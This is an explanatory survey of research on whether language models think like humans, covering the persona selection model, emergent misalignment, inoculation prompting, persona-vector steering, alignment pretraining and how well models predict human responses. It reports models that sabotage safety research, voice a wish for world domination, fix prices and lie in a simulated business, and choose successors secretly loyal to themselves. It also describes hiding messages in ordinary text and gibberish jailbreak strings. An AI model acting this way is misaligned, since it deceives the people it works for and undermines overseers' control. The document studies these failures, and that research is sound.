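Everything so far concerns the likeness of a model's output to human writing. A well-known argument holds that this likeness tells us very little about how the model works. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting people is a different task from being one, and a harder one. (GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT.)

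A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A person can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking the two primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting the line from left to right has to factorise 8633. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT will be able to do this for the products of very large primes. But a model that could would have a lower loss, so the training task still rewards improvement after the model is as able as the author.

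Predicting a mistake is also different from making one. Someone who misremembers 7 × 8 writes down 54. A model that predicts this answer needs information about the person's memory, and it may well be able to give the right answer, 56. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can work out which errors you will make and perform them on stage. Her performance doesn't show that she is as error-prone as you are. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, because their training task is different from being human and harder.

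Some readers replied that Yudkowsky was comparing a perfect predictor with real people. Real networks never reach the lowest possible loss, and a limited network might fall well short of human ability. His defenders said he only meant that the training task keeps rewarding progress beyond the human level. That claim is hard to dispute, but it is about ability, not about how the network makes its predictions. The argument that networks think differently from people depends only on the premise that the tasks are different.

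Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data in the same sense that an AI is a next-token predictor. We don't usually conclude from this that people lack beliefs or aims, and calling a network a next-token predictor doesn't settle whether it has them either.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues more directly against the idea that learning to predict people makes an AI work like them internally. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an actress learns to predict each drunk in a bar as an individual. She doesn't need to get drunk to do this, and being drunk would make her worse at it, since she might confuse one drunk with another. Someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would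 therefore adjust it away from drunkenness.

People often predict anger by imagining being angry themselves. According to the supplement, they can do this because human brains are built alike, so one person can use their own as a model of another's. A network starts out with nothing like a human brain, so it can't predict people this way. It also has to keep several possibilities open at once. In the disputed-question example, the best predictor gives weight to both A and B, while each writer only needs to believe one of them.

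The bar example favours this argument because drunkenness interferes with prediction, whereas other human processes may not. To predict the end of a worked multiplication, a network has to do the multiplication, or something equivalent, much as the writer did. So the argument shows that a predictor needn't share every state it predicts, but not which ones it might share. The important question is whether a network can predict people's beliefs and aims without sharing them, as it can with drunkenness, or has to reproduce them or something equivalent, as it does with multiplication.

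### Modelling beliefs and aims

Andreas argues that predicting what people write requires representing at least some of what they believe and want. People write to achieve things, so what they write next depends on their aims. A network that can infer those aims from the text so far will have a lower loss. He claims that the models of 2022 sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

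One of his examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote reviews with the matching attitude. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the unit's value changed the writing.

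Li and colleagues ran another experiment, using texts about simple laboratory procedures. They could tell whether the network represented a beaker as full or empty, even where the text didn't say so directly. When they edited the representation of a full beaker to make it empty, the network never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

A model can also keep a character's beliefs separate from the facts. In another of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. If the text describes Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. If the text says Pat has never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then adds that Pat is wrong. This supports Andreas's view, but it also fits Yudkowsky's point that predicting a mistake differs from making it.

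Andreas compares a model's beliefs and goals to those of a robot's planning software, and denies that the models are human-like in any general sense. The experiments cover narrow parts of a writer's mind, such as approval of a product. Models also still fail often. Even under Professor Smith's name, 42% of answers to TruthfulQA questions were still untruthful.

The simulator view builds on this idea by treating the network as something like a set of physical laws, and the people in its text as things that move according to those laws. In this view, the aims belong to the characters, so one network can write both sides of an argument, or end a scene in which a character desperately wants to survive, without having a stake in the outcome.

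The way pretraining works gives this view some support. The next token always comes from the human text, whatever the network predicted. The network therefore can't lower its loss by steering the text towards something easier to predict, so pretraining can't directly reward attempts to influence the world. Once developers reward outputs for their results, training can directly reward such attempts.

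### A mask or a simulation

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement likens a model's human-like behaviour to a mask over something unknown and not very human. A popular drawing illustrates the same idea with a shoggoth, a tentacled creature from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues describe a version of this view in which the network has aims of its own and plays its characters to serve them. They call the opposite extreme the operating system view, in which the network only runs the characters and has no aims.

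These views predict different behaviour. If the network has aims of its own, they should persist when the character changes, and appear even in text that has no character. They should also sometimes make its writing less realistic than it could be. If the network only simulates characters, its apparent aims should change with the character, and any oddities in its writing should come from the limits of its ability.

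Marks and colleagues tested whether a base model favours some tasks over others. They wrote a message from a user who would flip a coin to choose between two tasks, such as calculating the odds of a dice roll on heads or planning to poison a city's water supply on tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Across 50 versions, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave heads and tails about equal odds. A hidden preference for either task would have skewed the odds.

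The finished Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later training had shaped into one particular character, behaved differently. In the version with the dice roll, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. So it was no longer purely a predictor of human text. But the test doesn't show whether the network had acquired preferences of its own or the assistant's traits had spread to everything it wrote.

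In other cases the assistant seems to disappear without the usual dialogue format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without that format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view, because they usually see no sign of coherent goals outside dialogues.

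Strange mistakes are harder to interpret. Some models that are good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku has denied that 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues explain both mistakes in much the same way, as failed attempts to portray a human-like character. This explanation makes the mistakes consistent with the simulation view, but it also makes the view harder to refute, since nearly any inhuman behaviour could count as a failed attempt at a human one. To test it, researchers would have to predict in advance which mistakes a model's limits will produce.

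Marks and colleagues work for the company that makes these models, and they don't think their observations settle the question. All of these tests would miss an aim that affected behaviour only in rare situations. Reading the output more closely might not reveal it either. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* describes a way to make a model write plausible text in which every token also encodes part of an unrelated message. The result can read like something a person meant to write, even though the hidden message determined each word.

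## How later training picks one character out of many

A base model can continue a text in the voice of a physicist, a conspiracy theorist or a villain in a novel. A company selling an assistant wants the same voice every time. The simplest way to get it is to start a document in which a user talks to a helpful assistant, and let the base model write the assistant's lines. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The samples made a helpful reply the most probable continuation, so they didn't need to change the network.

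The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, holds that post-training does much the same thing permanently. A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can simulate in text. In this account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Users of Claude or ChatGPT mostly interact with this character, so asking what the Assistant would do is a good way to predict what the product will do.

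On this account, post-training can also teach the Assistant new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew the format Claude uses to call other software, so post-training has to teach it, and the network learns it as something the Assistant knows. The Assistant can also vary somewhat between conversations, because post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which each conversation narrows further.

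### Each training example as a clue

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as roughly a form of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The network starts with a probability for each character that the Assistant might be. A training example pairs an input x with an answer y. Characters who would probably have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it:

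P(k | x, y) = P(k) × P(y | x, k) / Σⱼ P(j) × P(y | x, j)

Here P(k) is the weight of character k before the example, and P(y | x, k) is the chance that this character would answer x with y.

Suppose the Assistant might be honest, careless or malicious, and developers train the network on code containing a security flaw that the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Weight at the start | After one flawed answer | After two |
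|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Careless | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Malicious | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

For the first flawed answer, multiplying each starting weight by the chance of a flaw gives 0.0097, 0.004 and 0.008. Their sum is 0.0217, and dividing each product by it gives the new weights.

The effect extends beyond code because the malicious character is malicious about other things too. If this character answers half of all questions about relationships cruelly and the other two never do, the chance of a cruel answer rises from 0.5% to 18% after one flawed piece of code and to 44% after two. This happens even though no training example mentioned relationships.

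If the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to use in a lesson, all three characters would have been almost equally likely to supply it, so the weights would hardly change. They also hardly change after a sound answer, because the honest character already had almost all the weight.

Real training adjusts the network's numbers to make the example answers more probable, without anyone carrying out this calculation. Taken literally, the calculation also implies that thousands of flawed answers should make the malicious character almost certain, but real models trained on thousands of them still behave normally most of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict version, in which a finished assistant is still only a predictor with revised weights.

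### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the invented one. They took an already post-trained assistant and trained it further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In one example, the user wants to finish a web page that receives patients' insurance details. The answer gives no explanation and reads the incoming data with a function documented as unsafe for data from untrusted sources.

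After this training, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions or people's interests, and they call misalignment that spreads from a narrow lesson "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

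Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical flawed code, but presented it as material for a security course. This changed the apparent intention of whoever supplied the code, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the difference in behaviour.

The drop in alignment appears in other models too. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and had GPT-4o score their answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42 and GPT-4o from 93 to 68. Training on secure code barely changed either model's score. Qwen3 fell from 93 to 61 after insecure code, but it also fell to 82 after secure code, so part of its drop probably came from further training of any kind.

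A model trained to use archaic names for birds can go on to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. This fits the persona selection model better than most rival explanations, because someone who uses those names is more likely to be writing in that period. If narrow training only damaged a model's good behaviour, there would be no reason for its answers to match a particular period.

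The comparison between insecure code and the security course is less robust. Nadaf repeated it on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version. The persona account predicts the opposite. The first step of training did push the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code lacked its educational framing, but this difference didn't show up in what the model wrote.

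Another explanation relies less on characters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models become broadly bad because training reaches that solution more easily than a narrow one. This may be the character explanation at another level. Perhaps broad badness is easier to learn because pretraining has already supplied characters who have it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

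If an action matters in training mainly as evidence about character, developers should be able to change what a model learns from the action without changing the action itself. Marks and colleagues make this point with a comparison to a child who plays a bully in a school play.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a training method. They changed the prompts in the training data to explicitly request the behaviour they didn't want the model to learn. For example, some coding answers passed the supplied tests but failed on any other input. They added a request for that kind of code to the prompts, trained a model on the answers, and then used the model without the request. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill.

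Marks and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar result. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers asked Claude to cheat during training, it no longer expressed that desire.

Wichers and colleagues found that requests worked better as inoculations if they had drawn out the behaviour more strongly before training. The Bayesian account predicts this, because an answer that every character would give is no evidence about which one gave it. But a simpler explanation also predicts it, since if the request already makes the bad answer very probable, the loss on that answer is low and training changes little. The result therefore supports the method more clearly than the theory about characters.

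The protection can also be partial. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on eight copies of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained on insecure code, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. Earlier work had found that training with this instruction reduced misalignment on the usual tests. But the inoculated copies still gave misaligned answers under various instructions that had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code. Only one of the test instructions was the malicious one used in training. The copies seem to have learned to misbehave when an instruction resembled that one, as if the child had learned to act but also to bully in any room that looked a bit like a theatre.

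### Looking for the character inside the network

Besides studying what models write, researchers have looked for the characters in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They search for a pattern that grows stronger when the text has some property, such as sarcasm. They then add or remove the pattern while the model writes, which they call steering, to test whether it affects the writing or is only correlated with the property.

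Marks and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with copies that had become misaligned through narrow training. Several patterns were more active in the copies. The "toxic persona" feature, as Wang and colleagues named it, controlled the misalignment most strongly, and steering with it could increase or suppress the bad behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The narrow training therefore seems to have strengthened something that the network already used for such characters.

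In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on four open-weight models. By steering single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

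Persona vectors extend the method to chosen traits. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns for "evil", for flattery and for a tendency to make things up. An instruction, a few examples in the conversation or further training could each strengthen the same pattern, which is some of the best evidence for treating training as a lasting version of prompting. The "evil" vector also broke down into more specific features, such as insults and psychological manipulation, that were active on examples of those things in pretraining text. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen and colleagues proposed measuring training data against such vectors so that developers could spot a harmful dataset before using it.

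Nadaf isolated a persona pattern by giving a model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Much the same pattern appeared across four unrelated subjects. When the pattern was added to a model with no harmful training, up to 45.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing it throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing.

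Those numbers are not decisive, because removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. The broad change may have failed to appear only because the model didn't learn from the examples at all. Nadaf also took the pattern from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that pretraining created it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) helps a little with this second problem. It found that activations from the pretrained model, measured before any narrow training, predicted how well aligned its later answers to particular questions would be.

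The Assistant also seems to be one of the characters the model learned earlier. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how strongly a model is behaving as its usual Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant sits at one extreme of this axis, close to helpful human professionals. Steering models away from that end made them respond as if they were not AI assistants, and emotional conversations could move them in the same direction without steering. The axis was already present in the base models, where it appeared to represent similar human characters.

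Marks and colleagues suggest that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than patterns that post-training creates from scratch. If so, researchers will mostly find the inherited ones, and the evidence will favour the persona selection model more than it should.

If later training picks a different character, the network should also still be able to play the others. Costa and Vicente tested this by having models answer 30 moral questions as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5, with each question repeated ten times per character. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before the insecure-code training and 73% afterwards, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The characters also became less consistent. After the insecure-code training, GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 character-question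 pairs, compared with two pairs after secure code and none before training.

The models didn't score detectably lower on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become worse at everything. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training both moves the Assistant towards a darker character and damages the model's ability to play characters at all. The persona selection model explains the first effect much better than the second.

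### Role models in the training text

If post-training draws on existing characters, the characters that pretraining supplies matter. Most famous AIs in fiction are bad examples for an assistant. Marks and colleagues mention the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They suggest adding newly written stories and other documents about admirable AIs to the training text. They think this is especially important for traits that few human characters have, such as being comfortable without lasting memory or able to work with many copies of oneself. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly as a description of such a character.

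Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four language models from scratch. Each was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in the third model's documents and badly in the fourth's.

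The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, first on questions about scenarios covered in the added documents, then on questions without matching documents.

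| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that web text makes models treacherous. The fall to 9% is much more impressive, especially because the rate fell similarly on questions without matching documents. But those questions covered the same broad kinds of risk, and the test resembled the added documents more closely than most real situations would.

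Between about three-fifths and four-fifths of the improvement survived post-training, depending on the instruction the models were given when tested. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same training in following instructions, refusing harmful requests and producing preferred answers. Before this training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action about 36 percentage points more often than the one with good examples. Afterwards, with no instruction about what they were, the two models chose it 34.9% and 13.2% of the time, a gap of 22 points. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 33.5% and 9.3%, a gap of 24 points. When the models were told only that they were AI assistants, which is closest to the wording used on the base models, the figures were 41.0% and 12.4%, a gap of 29 points.

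This post-training was lighter than what leading companies use. It included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse by users, whereas the test was about AIs deceiving people or seeking power. More intensive post-training, or safety examples closer to what was tested, might leave less of the original difference.

Other results fit the role-model idea less well. After post-training, the model pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AI had a misalignment rate of 26.9%, lower than the ordinary model's 34.9%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But exposure doesn't always help, since the rate was around 45% when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining.

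Fiction also worked less well than direct accounts of how AIs behave. The researchers tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They suspect that too many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and that small models may struggle to apply a story's lesson to a very different situation, such as a decision about their own successor. The documents about good AI also had little effect on models' results in general personality tests, and didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. The documents seem to have taught the models how an AI acts in certain situations more than they instilled a good character.

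### Emotions and a navy blue blazer

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human when nobody has asked them to. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

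Marks and colleagues argue that the network makes these claims because most of the characters available to it are human. Some of the examples can be explained without a character. "Our ancestors" is a stock phrase in popular science, so a model could copy it without representing the Assistant as having ancestors. The blazer example is better evidence for their explanation, because the model invented a body and clothes to suit its job.

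Assistants also express emotions. Claude models have expressed distress at repeated requests for harmful material, and joy after fixing a difficult bug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues don't know of anything in Claude's training that directly rewards such language, but they say Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, which may explain some of the joy. Gemini's panic is harder to explain as a result of training for usefulness, but a human player who was losing might well panic.

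*Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds that researchers can read the emotional content of a text from a base model's activations as accurately as from the finished assistant's. Post-training therefore didn't create the network's representation of emotion. But representing the emotion in a text is different from tending to express emotion, and neither shows that a model feels anything.

Developers could train assistants to deny having emotions, but the persona selection model suggests that the network might then learn that the Assistant has emotions and hides them. In a simpler case, an assistant with confidential instructions could tell a curious user either that it has none or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie, so training on it should favour characters more willing to lie. Marks and colleagues predict this but report no experiment that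 tests it.

### Can the model be wrong?

Marks and colleagues treat inhuman mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as bad portrayals of a human-like character. They compare them with a story in which somebody says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may have chosen the number for a reason unrelated to the character, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the third explanation would count against the persona selection model, and they think the first two are more likely for typical mistakes by assistants.

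This is reasonable when there is independent evidence of what the network can't do. For example, assistants have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and a network that receives the word as a few tokens rather than individual letters can be expected to have trouble counting them, whichever character it is playing. Researchers could also test the explanation by asking the same network to write as a mathematician, a child and a shopkeeper. A gap in the network's knowledge should affect all of them, so a mistake made only by the Assistant needs another explanation.

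Claude Haiku denied that 3 + 5 = 8 even though its own working contained the right answer, so ignorance can't explain the error. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network represented the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as someone knowledgeable and as someone who answers "No" to simple yes/no sums, perhaps suspecting a trick. They compare the network to an actor given contradictory stage directions.

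Researchers can search automatically for strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request. No plausible character would find such a string persuasive, so Marks and colleagues conclude that it corrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, rather like getting the author of a story drunk.

Each of these explanations could be true, but together they make the theory hard to refute. The same problem affects its successes. One reader of the post objected that most insecure code comes from sloppy programmers, not malicious ones. If training on insecure code had left models well behaved, the theory could have explained that result too.

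In the invented example, if the careless character has a starting weight of 0.20 and an 80% chance of adding a flaw, and the honest character's weight is reduced to 0.79, one flawed answer raises the careless character to 0.91 and the malicious one to only 0.05. Changing these numbers nearly reverses the prediction, even though the formula is the same. Nobody had measured the real numbers before the experiment.

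In reply, Sam Marks pointed out that the flaws in the training data look egregious and often appear for no apparent reason in a few lines of otherwise ordinary code. He also argued that the bird-name result would have been very hard to explain if it had gone the other way. That seems right. The theory is really tested only when people use it to predict beforehand which character a piece of behaviour suggests, and in some cases there are far fewer plausible characters to choose from than with insecure code. Tice and colleagues' experiment was a fairer test because the hypothesis, that stories about AI shape AI behaviour, came before the results. The results supported it well for the good examples and unevenly for the bad ones.

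### Aims that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues are less sure that the Assistant accounts for everything a model does in pursuit of a goal. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. A ruthless businessman would do the same, so the behaviour is consistent with a persona. But it doesn't show on its own whether the aim belongs to the character or to the underlying network.

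A network could deceive people without simulating a deceiver. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no character lies, and a search of the network for a lying character might find nothing. A similar mechanism could switch between characters until one kept the user talking, even if none of the characters had that goal.

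Post-training changes more than the Assistant's own lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when it is given the start of instructions for making anthrax, even with no user or Assistant in the text. As with the coin flips, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other text the network writes, or the network may have preferences of its own. Researchers have also found features that exist only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of all features.

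The main reason to expect characters to keep directing the network's behaviour is that pretraining has already given it a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals. Adapting that ability should be easier than building something new. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also acknowledge that AlphaZero learned without human games, so training for success can produce goal-directed behaviour without drawing on any character.

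It is still unclear how much post-training adds from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to acquire a new ability to solve hard chess puzzles. The persona selection model seemed to them to predict behaviour at least as well at the end of 2025 as before, even though companies had greatly expanded post-training that year. They think it could start to fail when developers train models for work that no human character has ever done, such as directly operating the machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

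## How closely text-trained models match human behaviour

Researchers can test how human a language model's behaviour is by giving it tasks that people have already done, such as surveys, bargaining games and psychology experiments. The result depends a lot on how they compare the model's answers with people's.

Suppose 100 people rate a new tax from 1 to 7. Half dislike it and answer 2, and half like it and answer 6. A model that always answers 4 matches their average exactly, although nobody gave that answer. But it misses the spread, because its answers have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0, while the people's have a standard deviation of 2.

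A model that answers 2 or 6 on the toss of a coin matches both the average and the spread of the real answers. But its answers don't depend on who likes the tax, so it is right about a particular person only half the time. It is off by 2 points on average, no closer than if it had always answered 4. Researchers can test whether a model captures individuals by checking whether its answers rise and fall with those of the people it stands in for. The correlation would be about 0 for the coin-tossing model and 1 for a perfect match.

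The negative log-likelihood, which is also used to train a clone, scores a model by the probability it gave to each response. A model that gives 2 and 6 a probability of one half each scores 0.69, and one that gives all seven answers equal probability scores 1.95. A model that could tell who liked the tax could score close to 0. The model that always says 4 has an infinite score because it gives zero probability to the answers people gave.

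### Predicting people in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used this score to compare models with people. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one transcript, the participant sees strings of letters and presses E for an English word and R for anything else. They correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk", but wrongly pressed it for "seaplane" too. To score well, a model has to give a high probability to the key the person pressed, even when the person was wrong.

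Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people's behaviour better in almost every direct comparison. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training that adds images.

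These effects are consistent but small, since researchers conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the base model beat a random score from the post-trained one about 53% of the time. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an average score of 1.557, equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 21%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because people are unpredictable and some tasks, such as free word association, allow a huge number of answers.

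However, the gap has grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, with the average d rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so worse pretraining doesn't explain the growing gap. This is only one family of models, and other companies' post-training may have changed differently.

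One possible explanation is that post-training makes models less random. Suppose 60% of people press the left key and 40% the right. A base model that gives left a probability of 0.6 scores 0.67. If post-training only raises this probability to 0.95, the score worsens to 1.23. Accuracy should stay the same, because the model still favours left and so still predicts 60% of people's choices correctly. But Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell too, so post-training must also have changed which answers the models favoured. They conclude that reduced randomness can't be the only cause, though it may be one of them.

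The gap appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in those on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language because they learned to predict human language, and that reasoning training replaces human rules of thumb with correct answers. The second suggestion fits how developers train reasoning models, since they don't reward a model for reproducing a common mistake. But post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model trained further on records of human choices, predicted human behaviour better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

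### Telling the model who to be

A popular way to make a model's answers more human is to describe the person it should imitate. Earlier studies found that this could make a model's answers resemble those of a whole population. Binz and colleagues tested whether it also helps with individuals. Before each transcript, they inserted a short interview containing what they knew about the participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

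It made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). The effect was no larger in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour. One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses. Thirty choices between gambles, for example, are better evidence of someone's taste for risk than their age is.

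In surveys, the model may have no such record to use. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied this case with 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and views on society, then answered questionnaires. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers to the questions they were testing.

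| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details were barely more useful than knowing the most common answer. This fits the null result from Psych-201 and is compatible with the earlier group-level success. If 60% of rural churchgoers support a policy and 45% of other people do, a model can reproduce both percentages exactly and still be wrong about many individuals.

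The interviews and surveys helped, and together they brought the model fairly close to people's own consistency. But a conventional statistical method that had seen other participants' answers to the same questions did about as well, at 72.6%. The extra information did not help the model predict choices in economic games played for real money. Its average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 when the participants played again two weeks later.

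Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 further studies with both the people and their twins, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was 0.20. It was 0.145 for twins built only from demographic details and 0.08 for a model given no information about the person. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

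The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.734 for the model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it was meant to imitate.

### Knowing what people do and doing it

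*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the way a group's answers divide. It combines 20 datasets of opinions, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and risky choices. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that gives every option an equal share scores 0. If 70% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives, a prediction of 60% would score 50 in a simplified version of the scoring. A prediction of 95% would score −25, even though it gets the majority choice right.

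Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models tested, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. None of the models dates from 2026, so current ones may do better, especially since larger models generally scored higher. Letting models reason for longer didn't help, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could think before answering. Models predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles or moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than simply predicting an even split between answers, perhaps because post-training discourages such answers as agreeing with a conspiracy theory.

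Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, and lowered them where people were most divided. On questions with two options, it stopped helping once people split more evenly than about 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues argue that this happens because pretraining penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything people write, whereas post-training usually rewards it for concentrating on the answers evaluators like best.

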